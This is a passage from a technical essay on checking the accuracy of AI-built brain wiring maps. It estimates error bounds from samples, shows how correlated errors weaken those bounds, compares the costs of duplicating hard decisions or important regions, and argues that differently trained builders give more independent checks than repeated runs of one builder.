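A human brain needs no larger a sample than a mouse brain. Even at the old price, a laboratory could show for $12 million that fewer than one neuron in 10,000 is wrong in a map of either brain. But this check would correct almost none of the errors, because nearly all of them would lie outside the sample.

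The laboratory has to define an error in advance, since hardly any two reconstructions of a neuron will match exactly. It might count a neuron as wrong if more than 1 percent of its synapses are missing or misassigned. It will probably find some errors, which makes the upper limit on the true error rate higher than if it had found none. With three errors among 3,000 neurons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3 percent.

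Scattered neurons make a better sample than a single block of tissue, because errors cluster around torn slices and poor staining. Checking many decisions on a few neurons has the same weakness. If a sample contains 100 decisions on each of 300 neurons, and errors on the same neuron have a correlation of 0.1, its 30,000 decisions are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. Finding no errors then rules out an error rate above 0.11 percent, instead of the 0.01 percent if all the decisions were independent.

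The formula also assumes that the second reconstruction would reveal every error in the sample. If the second builder repeats a share $s$ of the first builder's errors, finding no disagreements gives a weaker limit:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-s)}$$

In the earlier example of hard and easy places, the second builder repeated 32 percent of the first one's errors. A sample of 30,000 would rule out error rates above 0.015 percent in that case. If the second builder repeated 95 percent of the errors, the limit would rise to 0.2 percent, and if it repeated all of them, the sample would set no limit. The laboratory could estimate $s$, the share of errors repeated, from planted errors or from tissue with barcoded cells.

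### Repeating the hard or important parts

A laboratory that wants to correct errors as well as count them could duplicate only the places most likely to be wrong. In the same example, 2 percent of decisions were hard, and each builder got 40 percent of those wrong. Repeating just the hard decisions would expose 4,800 of the first builder's roughly 10,000 errors per million decisions, which is about 70 percent of the 6,800 or so that full duplication would expose.

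The saving in money would be smaller, because hard decisions take longer. If each takes ten times as long as an easy one, the hard 2 percent account for 17 percent of the work. On a human brain at $1 per neuron, repeating only the hard decisions would cost about $15 billion, compared with $86 billion for repeating all of them.

The laboratory also has to know where the reconstruction is difficult, and the first builder's confidence is an imperfect guide. It should therefore spend part of the saving on rechecking a random sample of the remaining decisions.

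Another option is to duplicate only the regions that matter most to the emulated person. Leaving out the cerebellum, for example, would exclude four-fifths of a human brain's neurons but only a tenth of its volume. Duplicating the rest would cost a fifth as much as duplicating the whole brain if the cost depends on the number of neurons, but nine-tenths as much if it depends on the volume of tissue, as the cost of segmentation largely does. A budget based only on the price per neuron could therefore be far too low.

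### A second method for synapses

A second synapse detector can reuse the neurons the first builder traced, which avoids repeating the most expensive part of the work. In the fly's compass circuit, changing only the detector altered the reconstructed wiring about four-fifths as much as switching to the most similar other fly. A second detector is therefore a good use of a limited budget.

The detector's main cost is another computer pass through the images. Even if that cost $800 million, as much as all the alignment and segmentation in the mouse estimate, it would be 3 percent of a $28 billion proofreading pass. But it would be about 11 times the cost of a $70 million proofreading pass, so the detector would have to become cheaper along with everything else.

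A laboratory could instead have a second AI system check each synapse that the first detector found. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At a hundredth of a cent each, checking them all would cost $16 billion. These checks would only remove false synapses, whereas a new detector might also find missing ones. Neither method would reveal that the first builder had joined a branch with real synapses to the wrong neuron.

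### Why cheap copies don't buy independence

Once a laboratory has trained an AI builder, running it again costs little more than the computing. This low cost could tempt a laboratory to run one builder many times and count the runs as separate checks, even though copies with the same training make most of the same mistakes.

Suppose rerunning the same builder costs 10 cents per neuron, and 90 percent of its mistakes recur in every run. Ten extra runs of a human brain would cost $86 billion and could expose at most 10 percent of the mistakes. For the same money, the laboratory could run one separately trained builder at $1 per neuron. If that builder shared 32 percent of the first builder's mistakes, it would expose the other 68 percent.

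Making a builder different is mostly a one-time cost. At FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit, a new collection as large as the 716,000 expert decisions from Brown and colleagues would take about eight person-years, or $160,000 at $10 an hour. Even at ten times that wage, the collection would cost a tiny fraction of one human pass. New segmentation labels and another design would add to the cost.

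Small projects may have less choice of segmentation model. Huang and colleagues point out that such projects may lack the computing power and labelled data to train a leading one. If they all borrow the same model, they will save money, but their reconstructions will share its errors.

A laboratory can test the value of a differently trained builder on a small brain before paying for one on a large brain. Schons estimates that processing for small animals has recently cost about $100 per neuron, so a second reconstruction of the male fly from the existing images should cost no more than about $17 million. The laboratory could then compare both reconstructions with expert labels from parts of that fly to see how many errors the two builders share.
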